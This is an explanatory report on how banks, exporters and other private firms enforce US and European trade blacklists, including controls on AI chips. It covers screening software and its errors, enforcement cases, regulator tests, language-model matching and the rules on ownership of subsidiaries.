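# How private firms enforce technology blacklists: screening, overcompliance and the case of AI chips

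## How does a government blacklist come to be enforced by private firms?

A trade blacklist is a public list on which a government names companies, organisations and people with whom it restricts some or all business. Governments use such lists against weapons programmes, terrorist groups and drug traffickers, and in recent years against buyers of advanced chips, including those used to train AI systems. The government decides whom to name (each naming is called a listing), but private companies do most of the enforcement, as when a bank's software holds up a payment or a distributor turns down an order. De Amicis and Stewart write in *Sanctions on Steroids* that sanctions are "not self-enforcing" and fail unless companies review and change their dealings with customers and suppliers. An international agreement to limit AI development would probably have to rely on many of the same companies,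 so it is worth knowing in detail how well they enforce blacklists now.

### What a listing does in law

Two American lists do most of the work, and they differ a good deal in what they forbid.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, maintains the Entity List. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds for listing to include conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, describe the effect of listing as a licence requirement. Anyone who wants to send a listed party an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (the US export rules, which cover American goods and some foreign goods that depend on American technology) must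 first get permission. Depending on the party, the requirement applies to every covered item or only to certain ones. It also applies when the listed party is only the purchaser or the forwarding agent, and BIS most often reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Other business remains lawful. An American company may buy from a listed firm, and the export rules do not in themselves forbid a bank to wire it money, although BIS treats any transaction with a listed party as a warning sign.

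The Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is the harsher instrument. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on it, and they must freeze any property of a listed person that they come to hold. According to OFAC, the owner keeps title to frozen property but cannot use it, and whoever holds it must report it within 10 business days. The same rules apply to unlisted companies if listed persons own half or more of them. OFAC also runs milder programmes that ban only certain types of transaction with the people they name.

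A company that rents out computing power can keep its bank account and go on selling its services if it is on the Entity List, but it needs a licence for new servers, and often for spare parts, that it will probably not get. If it were on the SDN List, it could not lawfully buy even ordinary goods, such as office chairs, from an American shop.

Under both listings, exporters have a legal duty to avoid the forbidden export, but the government does not station officials in their warehouses. Each firm works out for itself how to comply. BIS only recommends that exporters compare the parties to a transaction with the list, a check known as screening.

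### What a firm is supposed to know

Some of these rules impose strict liability, which means that a firm is liable for a violation whatever it knew or intended. OFAC can impose civil penalties on this basis. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier 2023) gives an example from export control. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for aiding and abetting violations after it delivered packages of controlled items to places including Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China. FedEx argued that it carries millions of packages a day and does not know what is in them, but a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the department could interpret the ban on aiding and abetting as imposing strict liability. Verdier expects some carriers to find that leaving a market is the only practical way to control the risk.

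Other export offences depend on knowledge, which BIS defines broadly. The definition covers positive knowledge and also "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, which officials may infer from conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. This wording has been in the export rules since 1996, according to the law-school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, but its heavy use is more recent. The blog's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software, over sales to China. BIS's part of that settlement depended on what the company had reason to know, and the article presents this as an escalation.

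A red flag is a sign that something about a sale may be wrong. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter that sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless a rule expressly requires otherwise. If the information that reaches the firm contains a red flag, the firm must inquire into the end use, the end user and the destination. It can go ahead with the sale if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait, because going ahead risks a finding that it knew something was wrong. The supplement's examples of red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

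This arrangement gives firms a reason to ask their customers few questions, because each red flag they uncover brings work and legal exposure. BIS tries to counter this by forbidding firms to "self-blind", as a firm would if it told sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. It also warns that a firm may have to answer for what a single employee knew. But the ban covers only blocking information that would have arrived in the normal course of business, so it does not require an exporter to investigate an order that looks unremarkable.

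Banks may face a stricter standard. A rule called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to finance or service an item while knowing that its export was or will be illegal. Davis Polk, a law firm, reads BIS's guidance on that rule as requiring banks to investigate and screen for violations.

### When a third party makes a good enforcer

The usual vocabulary for this kind of enforcement comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of a wrong but could have prevented it. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases in which these third parties can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, which makes them "de facto cops on the beat".

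The strategy makes sense only when four conditions hold. Penalties aimed at the wrongdoer must be too weak or fail to reach it, as with a front company abroad that has a rented office and no assets. The third party must lack a strong enough reason of its own to intervene, which is usually true of a seller paid by the unit. It must be able to detect the misconduct at a tolerable cost. Its refusal must also be effective, which it won't be if the buyer can easily go to a rival. Many firms meet only one of these last two conditions.

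Kraakman's examples included the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. A server exporter differs from these third parties because the export rules bind it directly, so it is itself the violator if it ships without a required licence. Smith and Poplin observe in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”* that banks, likewise, are both the principal enforcers of US sanctions and targets of enforcement.

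Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, is sceptical that gatekeeper liability can be justified in general. Gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongs, and they depend for their income on the clients they are supposed to watch. Several of them usually work on the same deal, which leaves gaps between them. Justifying gatekeeper liability would require showing that adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, including punishing the wrongdoers directly, and Tuch thinks this is close to impossible. His subject, though, is corporate fraud, where prosecutors can usually reach the company that lied. Direct punishment is less effective when a smuggler or end user is in a country that will not cooperate, so the case for gatekeeper liability is stronger there.

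### One order, six firms

Larch Compute is an invented buyer, registered a year ago in Southeast Asia. It wants to buy 500 servers with eight AI chips each, 4,000 chips in all, for a data centre in a neighbouring country. Unknown to any of the suppliers, a Chinese company on the Entity List is behind Larch and plans to have the servers trucked out after delivery.

The chip designer sells to server makers and may never sign anything with Larch. It sees demand in bulk, and learns Larch's name only if it requires its partners to report their end customers. It can still withhold the chips, and later the software updates and repairs. A buyer who needs that particular chip can otherwise get it only through resale.

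The server maker knows the configuration, the delivery address and whether the customer wants engineers on site. If Larch declines an installation service that normally comes with the sale, that is one of the red flags on BIS's list. The server maker can refuse to build the machines or to service them afterwards.

The distributor meets Larch directly. It can see how young the company is, how it proposes to pay and how vague its staff become when asked about customers. It can refuse the order, but then it loses its margin. Companies further up the chain see only the distributor's name. When an order for advanced computing equipment leaves the ultimate owner or user uncertain, BIS treats that as a red flag in itself, and the supplier must resolve the uncertainty before going ahead.

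The data centre's operator learns things that the others cannot, such as whether the servers arrived, how much power they draw and whether a lorry took them away in the third month. It learns these things only after the export has happened, though it can still refuse space and electricity. If the Chinese company had left the machines where they were and logged in from abroad, the racks would have looked normal.

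Larch's bank sees who pays whom and how much. It also sees invoices if the deal uses a letter of credit, but a plain wire transfer may not mention chips. The bank can stop the payment or close the account. Finally, the carrier knows the consignee, declared description, weight and route, and it can refuse the shipment. A delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder would be a red flag. Otherwise, 500 servers look like any other heavy electronics, and a shipper refused by one airline can use another on the same route.

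The chip designer's refusal would hurt the buyer most, but the designer knows less about the buyer than most firms in the chain. The distributor and the data centre know more but are easier to replace. Each of the six firms might notice one slight oddity about Larch, not enough to stop a sale, though together the oddities would look damning. To address this kind of problem, Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to collaborate, since they may suspect nothing until they share what they know.

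### Refusing too much and too little

Suppose instead that Larch is honest, but the distributor drops it anyway because a young company in that region looks risky. This is overcompliance, which means refusing or restricting lawful business because of sanctions or export controls. The term has no authoritative definition. Verdier uses a broad one, under which a firm overcomplies when it forgoes an otherwise desirable transaction that the law does not require it to forgo, and he describes the forms this takes in sanctions practice. A bank may cut every tie with a Russian bank when the sanctions forbid only certain accounts, or drop a company that no government has listed because one of its executives is on a list. A European bank may apply American sanctions that do not bind it.

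Undercompliance, the opposite error, means doing business that the law forbids or skipping checks that it requires. In the first version of the example, where Larch is a front company, the distributor undercomplies if it notices a red flag and ships without asking about it. The boundary can be disputed. Many foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned parties from dollar payment messages before passing them to American banks. They said that their own offices had already checked the payments and that they only wanted to avoid needless delays. US authorities considered this evasion, and many of the banks paid large fines.

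De-risking is broader and cruder than a single refusal. The term comes from anti-money-laundering rules. The European Banking Authority, in a definition Verdier quotes, applies it to banks that refuse or end relationships with individual customers or whole categories of them because of higher risk. In the sense most relevant here, the bank stops judging customers one at a time. If Larch's bank closes the accounts of every electronics trader in the country, it has de-risked, and some of those traders may well have been smugglers. The same firm can overcomply with some rules and fail to comply with others, so van Essen's *Caught in the Middle* treats overcompliance and non-compliance with EU sanctions as a single subject.

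### Why a list has force with few inspectors behind it

In *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, Olson (2026) points out that OFAC has limited resources and can examine only a small fraction of world trade. Olson argues that it gets more deterrence per case by pursuing large, visible firms than small ones. Preble and Early add in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* that this should work partly because enforcement actions also name and shame, and a well-known company has more reputation to lose than an obscure one. The same reasoning implies that shaming won't deter a trading company newly set up to handle one shipment, because it has no reputation to lose, so the deterrent has to act on its suppliers and its bank.

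The more basic reason banks enforce US financial sanctions is that they need access to dollars. Smith and Poplin report that the dollar was on one side of 88 percent of foreign-exchange trades in a 2016 survey, and that it is used in about half of international payments. A foreign bank generally needs an account at an American bank to settle in dollars, and it may not survive losing that access. Legal settlements can extend screening further. HSBC's 2012 agreement with the Justice Department, which Verdier cites, committed the bank to screen against OFAC's lists in all jurisdictions and currencies, including through affiliates that US sanctions did not directly bind. The Entity List relies instead on buyers' need for American technology.

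Gordon (2025) counts corporate decisions among the important reasons sanctions work, and also among the causes of the harm they do. Companies can refuse buyers who are not on any list, because a private company may in general choose its customers. However, a signed contract may oblige it to deliver, and the EU's Blocking Statute forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions. Export guidance also pushes firms to look beyond the list. BIS advises them to refrain from a sale if they cannot explain a red flag, even when no government has listed the buyer. Nvidia put the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, more than a year before the US added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

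A listed company can petition a committee of officials from several departments for removal. The committee has 30 days from receiving the request to review it, and the company gets a written decision. A buyer dropped by a supplier has no such procedure and may never learn why. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees firms that police other firms as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system gives those firms broad authority without accountability.

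## How does screening work, and what errors does it make?

For an exporter with a few dozen customers, screening can be little more than looking up names on a list. A large bank has to compare millions of customers, and the payments they send, with lists that change at short notice, so it uses software and its staff review only what the software flags. Most of the problems come from using names as identifiers, since a person's name may be spelled several ways and thousands of people may share the same spelling.

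### From a name to a decision

The firm begins by collecting details of the parties. Guidance from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, covers screening of both reference data (the firm's standing records of customers and suppliers) and transactions as they go through. A customer record may include a date of birth or a company registration number, while a payment message may contain little more than the other party's name and address.

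The software then normalises the text, putting it into a standard form to remove trivial differences. It turns everything into lower case, strips out punctuation and expands common abbreviations, so that "Larch Compute Ltd." and "LARCH COMPUTE LIMITED" become the same string. Allen and Hatfield (2025) used 17 such replacements for company names and 37 for street addresses in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They note that even simple replacements can go wrong, because "St." may stand for "Street" or "Saint".

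The software then compares names with those on the list. Exact matching would miss misspellings, so firms use fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are. The law firm Ashurst calls this the bare minimum for any screening tool. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. To get a score out of 100, the software can divide the distance by the length of the longer name, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100.

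Suppose the surname Petrov is on a list. A customer called Petroff may well have the same Russian name in an older spelling. Turning Petrov into Petroff takes two edits, changing the v to an f and adding another f, and since the longer name has seven letters, the score is 71. Perov is a different surname, but it is only one deletion away from Petrov, so it scores 83.

The firm sets a threshold, and any pair of names that scores above it produces an alert. Allen and Hatfield treat thresholds between 80 and 95 as realistic. At 80, the software would flag Perov but miss Petroff. Firms can reduce such errors by combining several measures. OFAC's own search tool uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler (which gives extra weight to the beginning of a name), and an algorithm that compares how names sound.

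An analyst then compares other details on file, such as the date of birth, address or nationality, with the list entry. If the details clearly differ, the analyst closes the alert and the payment or order goes ahead. If they agree, or there is too little information to tell, the analyst passes the case to a specialist, who may ask the customer for documents. If the firm confirms the match, it freezes the property or withholds the goods, depending on which list the name is on.

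Firms have to screen existing customers again whenever a list changes, because a customer who passed earlier may since have been added. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that about two-thirds of the firms it examined said they loaded list updates within a day. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), considers even a 24-hour delay risky. EU sanctions bind firms from the moment of publication, and a newly listed party has most reason to move its money in the first hours. The FCA describes a British retail bank that screened a payment properly when it first went through. The government then sanctioned the sender, and when the payment bounced shortly afterwards, the bank returned the money without a second check instead of freezing it as it should have.

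### Names that change alphabets

Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists, according to Allen and Hatfield. Normalising is less reliable for names from all four because there is often no single correct way to write them in Roman letters. Ordinary Arabic writing omits most short vowels, so whoever transcribes a name has to supply them, and the same name can appear as Muhammad, Mohamed or Mohammed. The Chinese surname spelled Xu on a mainland passport is usually spelled Hsu in Taiwan. Those spellings differ by two edits in a three-letter name, which gives a score of 33. No usable threshold is that low, so matching them requires a table of equivalents.

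Transliteration also causes false alarms because it discards information. Chinese names written with different characters and spoken with different tones can have the same Roman spelling. Many thousands of people are called Zhang Wei. If one of them is on a list, all the others match the entry exactly, so a stricter threshold won't remove these false alarms.

Comparing names in the original script avoids part of this problem, but the firm's systems have to support it. OFAC (2023) found that Microsoft's screening had missed the Cyrillic and Chinese names of listed parties, although many customers in Russia and China had entered their details in those scripts. Microsoft also failed to combine names, addresses and tax numbers held in separate databases, and it was sometimes late in rescreening existing customers. It paid OFAC about $2.98 million over 1,339 apparent violations. Some of the buyers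 were unlisted companies owned by listed parties, and comparing names cannot identify such companies, whatever the script.

A British case shows how a difference of a few letters can cause a screen to miss a sanctioned customer, even when the bank already has the information it needs. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), concerns a person on the UK sanctions list who opened an account with Bank of Scotland in February 2023. The spelling in the customer's passport differed from the list by two characters in the forename and one in the surname, and the middle name was missing. The sanctions screen raised no alert, although OFSI describes the character changes as common equivalents between Russian and English.

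The next day a separate screen flagged the customer. It looked for politically exposed persons, people in prominent public positions whom banks watch for signs of corruption, and used a commercial list that included the variant spelling. A reviewer took up the alert on 20 February, 14 days after the account opened, and discovered that the customer was under sanctions. But the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the name, when only the EU had. The bank had not explicitly told staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to the sanctions team. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February. OFSI set the penalty at £160,000, half of what it would have charged if the bank had not come forward. OFSI says in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) that the case shows its interest in how effectively controls operate, as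 well as in whether firms have them.

### Why nearly every alert is false

Screening results depend more on how few of a firm's customers are listed than on any detail of the software. Suppose a firm screens 1,000,000 parties, of whom 100 are on a list. Its software catches 95 percent of the listed parties and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. This produces 95 correct alerts and 19,998 false ones, so fewer than 0.5 percent of the alerts, or about one in 210, are correct.

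If the firm raises the threshold, it wrongly flags fewer unlisted parties but misses more listed ones. The rates in this table are also invented. The low threshold wrongly flags 6 percent of unlisted parties, and the high one flags 0.2 percent.

| Threshold | Listed parties caught | Listed parties missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 59,994 | 0.16% |
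| Middle | 95 | 5 | 19,998 | 0.47% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.8% |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the middle setting takes roughly one person's working year. The low setting takes three years and finds four more listed parties, with about 10,000 additional alerts for each. The high setting takes less than two months but misses a fifth of the parties the firm is looking for. None of these settings is obviously correct, because the choice depends on how bad a miss would be. A bank that faces strict liability may see this differently from a customer whose wages are delayed while an alert awaits review.

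At the middle setting, an analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99.5 percent of the time. The FCA reports that analysts at one wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped the mandatory escalation procedure. The bank then processed salary payments connected with ships whose owner was under sanctions. Firms can also reduce the workload by turning away the kinds of customer that trigger alerts, which is one motive for refusing lawful business.

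Real matches seem to be rarer still at many firms. Among firms that reported to the FCA and screened automatically or repeatedly, 95 percent had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. Most of them may have no listed customers. But a firm whose software had stopped working would also find no matches, and it can check for this only by entering names that should produce an alert.

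### Apple and Amazon

Apple's screening missed a sanctioned company whose name was punctuated and capitalised differently in Apple's records. On 24 February 2015 OFAC added SIS, a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's store, to the SDN List as a significant foreign narcotics trafficker, along with its majority owner. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple said its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

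By plain edit distance, with capitals counted as different letters, those two strings are six edits apart and score 40. If the software first converts both to lower case and removes the full stops, they are identical. (OFAC's release quotes the list entry in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.", so the punctuation may have mattered more than Apple's explanation suggests. The full stops alone would bring the score down to 70.)

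Apple had two other chances to notice. The address in its files matched the one on the SDN List, but the screening did not pick this up. Apple also had the owner's full name, but recorded as an "account administrator", and it screened only people recorded as developers. Apple identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its tool, but kept paying for some of the blocked apps for several months because SIS had transferred them to another company. OFAC found that Apple had shown reckless disregard for the sanctions, though it classed the case as non-egregious and gave credit for voluntary disclosure. Apple paid $466,912; the statutory maximum was about $74 million. It then reconfigured the tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and national company suffixes, and began screening the people and banks that receive developers' money.

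Amazon's errors were broader. OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 the company took orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from embassies of sanctioned countries and from people on the SDN List. Its software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", even though only the region was misspelled. It also did not flag orders going to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred instances, it missed listed persons whose names and addresses were spelled correctly, so better fuzzy matching alone would not have prevented all the errors.

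The goods, mostly cheap consumer items, were worth about $269,000 altogether. OFAC's guidelines set the base penalty at half that value for non-egregious cases that a company discloses itself, and Amazon paid $134,523. The statutory maximum was more than $1 billion.

These cases do not show how often screening fails, because Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Bank of Scotland all reported their own violations, and nobody can count the misses that firms have not found.

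### What regulators found when they tested the software

Tests with known names come closer to measuring an error rate. The FCA has run such tests on British financial firms, using entries from the UK Sanctions List. When the names matched the list exactly, 90 percent of the alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party. When the FCA changed the names slightly, such as with minor misspellings, the figure was 75 percent. Results improved over the course of the programme.

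Those percentages are the share of alerts that were correct, not the share of listed names that the systems caught. A system that raised alerts on only ten of 100 names, nine of them correctly, would also score 90 percent. *The FCA's Wakeup Call*, which LaPorte wrote for the screening vendor FinScan, reports the figure as 90 percent "accuracy" for exact matches, a term that could be mistaken for the share of listed names caught. The percentages are also consistent with the base-rate arithmetic, because a test file presumably contains a far higher proportion of listed names than a real customer base does, so a much larger share of its alerts will be right.

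The FCA found several reasons why screening systems missed names. At some firms, a title such as "Dr" or "Sheikh" attached to a name could lower the match score below the threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Some very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. In several cases, the firm could not explain the failure and had to ask its software supplier.

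In 2025 FIN-FSA tested how well the screening systems of 17 banks and payment companies detect listed names, which the British percentages do not measure. It used copies of the systems with their normal settings. Most firms did well when the names appeared exactly as on the official lists, though four did poorly. When FIN-FSA removed or replaced letters, or altered dates of birth, only seven firms achieved good results in customer screening and only five in payment screening. Eight firms' systems detected names on Finland's own asset-freezing list poorly or not at all, although that part of the test used only nine names.

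More than half of the Finnish firms had outsourced the maintenance of their screening systems, and the tested firms that had done so were less accurate with both exact and altered names. Outsourcing may not be the cause, since firms that outsource may also be smaller or have fewer specialists. But the result fits the FCA's finding that some firms did not understand the systems they had bought.

### Language models and vendors' claims

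The best independent evidence on newer tools is Allen and Hatfield's experiment with large language models. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and used GPT-4o to help write close variants, some meant to refer to the same party or place and others to a different one. Models from four other families then scored each pair from 0 to 100. Compared with the best conventional method, and after careful normalising, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives and found 11 percent more of the true matches. They could match "Int'l" with "International", for example, without a rule for it.

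The language models were also much slower, taking about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, while the conventional methods took about seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which ordinary fuzzy matching handles the easy pairs and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

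The results may not carry over to the hardest names, because the test left out personal names and its ten countries all use the Roman alphabet. Half of the pairs were true matches, a share far higher than a bank would see in practice. If the 92 percent reduction did apply to the invented firm at its middle threshold, the firm would get about 1,600 false alerts and 95 correct ones. One alert in 18 would be right, compared with one in 210 without the reduction, but the firm would still have many innocent people to clear.

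Tests also differ on what counts as a correct answer. In the Federal Reserve test, "Mellot Insurance Corp." and "Mellat Insurance Company" are different companies, so a model should reject the match. FIN-FSA, however, altered some names by replacing a single letter and expected the software to find them. A model that does well on the American test might therefore do badly on the Finnish one. Without more information, nobody can tell whether a changed letter is a coincidence, a typing error or an attempt at evasion.

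Vendors' own figures need more caution. Sayari's *Top 3 U.S. Bank* (2026), a case study by a company that sells screening technology, gives 90 to 95 percent as the industry benchmark for the share of analysts' time spent on false positives, and claims that its product reduces this waste. The benchmark is plausible, because listed parties are so rare that even good software would produce a similar figure, but the claim about the product is the seller's own. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a more limited use of language models by a supplier of list data. Two models judge whether entries on different watchlists refer to the same person, with one instructed to look for reasons to distrust the proposed answer. When they disagree, a human decides. This helps clean up the lists, but it is little evidence of how well a bank would catch a listed customer. None of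 these tools would stop Larch Compute, the invented front company, by its name, because that name is not on a list.

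## Why does screening depend on knowing who owns a company?

A listed firm that wants servers can cheaply set up a subsidiary under a new name and order through it. If the law restricts only the listed firm, selling to the subsidiary may be lawful. If the law also restricts companies the listed firm owns, the sale is illegal, but checking the subsidiary's name against the list won't reveal that. For most of their history, the two main American lists have treated subsidiaries differently.

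### A subsidiary with a clean name

For the Entity List, BIS traditionally used a "legally distinct" standard, which it describes in an interim final rule in the Federal Register (2025). The restrictions covered the listed company and any part of it without a separate legal existence, such as a branch trading under another name. They did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. Location also mattered. If BIS had listed a company under China, its sales office in Malaysia could still buy unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

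Suppose the Chinese company behind Larch Compute openly owns all of Larch's shares. Under the old standard, the Entity List did not stop a distributor who knew this from selling servers to Larch, although other chip controls might require a licence. The distributor would break the Entity List rules only if the servers were really for the parent, so it would have to judge what the two companies were going to do with them.

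BIS complained that this standard let listed companies set up new firms abroad to deceive exporters, and that it had to keep issuing rules to list those firms one by one. BIS was always likely to fall behind, because a committee from several departments has to vote on each addition, while a new company can be set up within days.

In September 2025 BIS replaced the legally distinct standard with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The rule was in force for six weeks before the US government suspended it during a trade truce with China, and it was still suspended in late November 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the legally distinct standard applies again during the suspension. OFAC's equivalent rule for the SDN List is older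 and remains in force.

### How to count to 50 percent

Since 2008, OFAC has presumed that a blocked person (someone whose property Americans must freeze) has an interest in any company that person owns at least half of. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC informally advised until August 2014 that a company was not automatically blocked if several blocked owners each held less than half, so two partners on the SDN List could each have held 49 percent without the company being automatically blocked. In its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC began counting the holdings of all blocked persons together, whether held directly or through other companies. BIS modelled the Affiliates Rule on that guidance.

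In an example from the National Law Review, two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 20 percent of a third company. The Affiliates Rule would cover the third company because their combined stake meets the 50 percent threshold, even though neither owner has a majority. If either sold one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the rule would no longer cover the company.

The two owners may face different restrictions. In an example from BIS, one listed company needs a licence for every item under the export rules, with a presumption of denial, while another needs a licence for fewer items and gets case-by-case review. If they hold 35 and 15 percent of a joint company, the harsher terms apply to it, even if the owner under those terms is the one with 15 percent.

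In a chain of companies, the ownership test applies to each company in turn, starting from the top. Suppose that A, a listed firm, holds 50 percent of B, and B holds 50 percent of C. Because A holds half of B, the rules treat B as if it were listed. B's entire 50 percent stake in C then counts, so C is covered, even though A's economic share of C is half of a half, or 25 percent, which is below the threshold. If C held half of another company, D, that company would be covered too, even though A's economic share of it would be only 12.5 percent.

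The same method can also exclude a company. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that if blocked persons own less than half of a company, that company's stakes in other companies are not counted. If a blocked person, A, held 49 percent of B, and B held all of C, A would have a 49 percent economic share of C, but neither B nor C would be covered.

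| Who owns what | Listed parties' economic share of C | Stake in C that counts | Is C covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed firms hold 30% and 20% of C | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed firm holds 50% of B; B holds 50% of C | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed firm holds 50% of B and 25% of C; B holds another 25% of C | 37.5% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed firm holds 49% of B; B holds 100% of C | 49% | 0% | No |

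Counting this way makes some sense if the worry is diversion, because a parent that owns half of B can usually influence how B uses all its shares in C, whatever part of C's profits reaches the parent. But it means the supplier has to trace ownership from the customer's immediate shareholders all the way to the top.

### Control without ownership

A listed party can run a company without owning half of it. In one of Cleary Gottlieb's examples, a blocked person owns 45 percent of a company and controls it, but the company is not blocked under OFAC's general rule. A listed firm might hold 49 percent and appoint most of the board, or own nothing and exert influence through a large loan or a friendly manager who holds the shares. An owner who is about to be listed can also reduce a majority stake to 49 percent and change nothing else.

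Both agencies address this gap by telling firms to be careful. OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked person controls or owns a large minority stake in, because it may list those companies later. It also reminds Americans that they may not deal with the blocked person through such a company. Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag. The supplier then has to look further, but those ties alone do not bring the customer under the listing.

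The agencies could instead add control to the test. According to OFAC's 2014 guidance, some sanctions programmes, including those on Cuba and Sudan at the time, already covered companies on the basis of ownership or control. British and EU asset freezes also cover companies that a listed person controls. This closes the gap in principle, but a control test is harder for private firms to apply. Two analysts with the same shareholder records should calculate the same percentage, but they could easily disagree about whether a minority owner with a veto over the budget controls the company. A bank that fears a fine has a strong reason to assume that he does. BIS asked for comments on a threshold below 50 percent, which would catch more minority owners without requiring such judgements but would still miss people who control a company without owning shares.

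A November 2026 BIS rule on data centres uses a different test, based on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Someone still has to identify the parent, and questions about Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that Nvidia stopped supplying, have partly concerned who is behind it.

### When the exporter cannot establish who owns the buyer

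BIS's general guidance lets an exporter who sees no red flag rely on what the customer says. The Affiliates Rule makes that much less safe. According to the Federal Register notice, exporters have an affirmative duty to determine who owns the other parties to a transaction, and they are strictly liable if they ship without a required licence to a company that turns out to be owned by listed parties. Finding no match in the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined search tool for restricted parties, is no longer enough, because the list contains only the names the government has published.

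The rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's guidance. Under this red flag, a distributor that knows a company on the Entity List owns shares in Larch, but not how many, must try to find out the percentage. If it can't, it needs whatever licence a sale to the listed owner would require, unless a licence exception applies. Its application must name the listed owner, describe its inquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS can work out that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary.

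Red Flag 29 applies only if the distributor knows, in the export rules' broad sense of the word, that a listed party holds a stake in the customer. A distributor that has found no owners at all, and no sign of a listed one, does not have to apply for a licence under Red Flag 29. But if a listed company does own Larch, the distributor has still broken the rule, and its ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. BIS therefore expects firms to investigate in proportion to the risk. A cautious distributor may decide that turning the customer away is cheaper than investigating.

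BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 additional licence applications a year. It allows 29.4 minutes for completing each form, or about 120 hours a year for the whole country. This is a poor measure of the rule's burden, because firms would also have to check the ownership of a great many foreign customers that turn out to have no listed owner and never need a licence. BIS concedes that checking ownership takes more time and money than checking names, especially where ownership is private. It answers that exporters should already be tracing owners to comply with OFAC's rule, and that they can buy ownership data from commercial vendors. This answer is only partly convincing, because a firm could reuse its methods but would have to trace the holdings of a different set of listed parties.

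### A rule that depends on a trade truce

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS published it the next day. It never applied in full, because a temporary licence let firms keep supplying affiliates in a group of mostly allied countries, along with certain joint ventures, until about the end of November. By then the rule had been suspended.

China tightened its controls on rare earth minerals in October 2025. Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Busan at the end of that month, and the United States agreed to pause the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a pause in the Chinese controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, and it was due to return automatically a year later. On 9 November 2026, the day the pause was to end, the bureau's *Extension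 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause to 10 January 2027, to match the new end date of the two governments' truce.

That date had not changed by late November, so the Affiliates Rule will come back in January unless BIS acts. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported on 26 November that the two sides were negotiating a further extension of the truce. China had just extended to 27 January its suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States. But that week Washington had also announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China.

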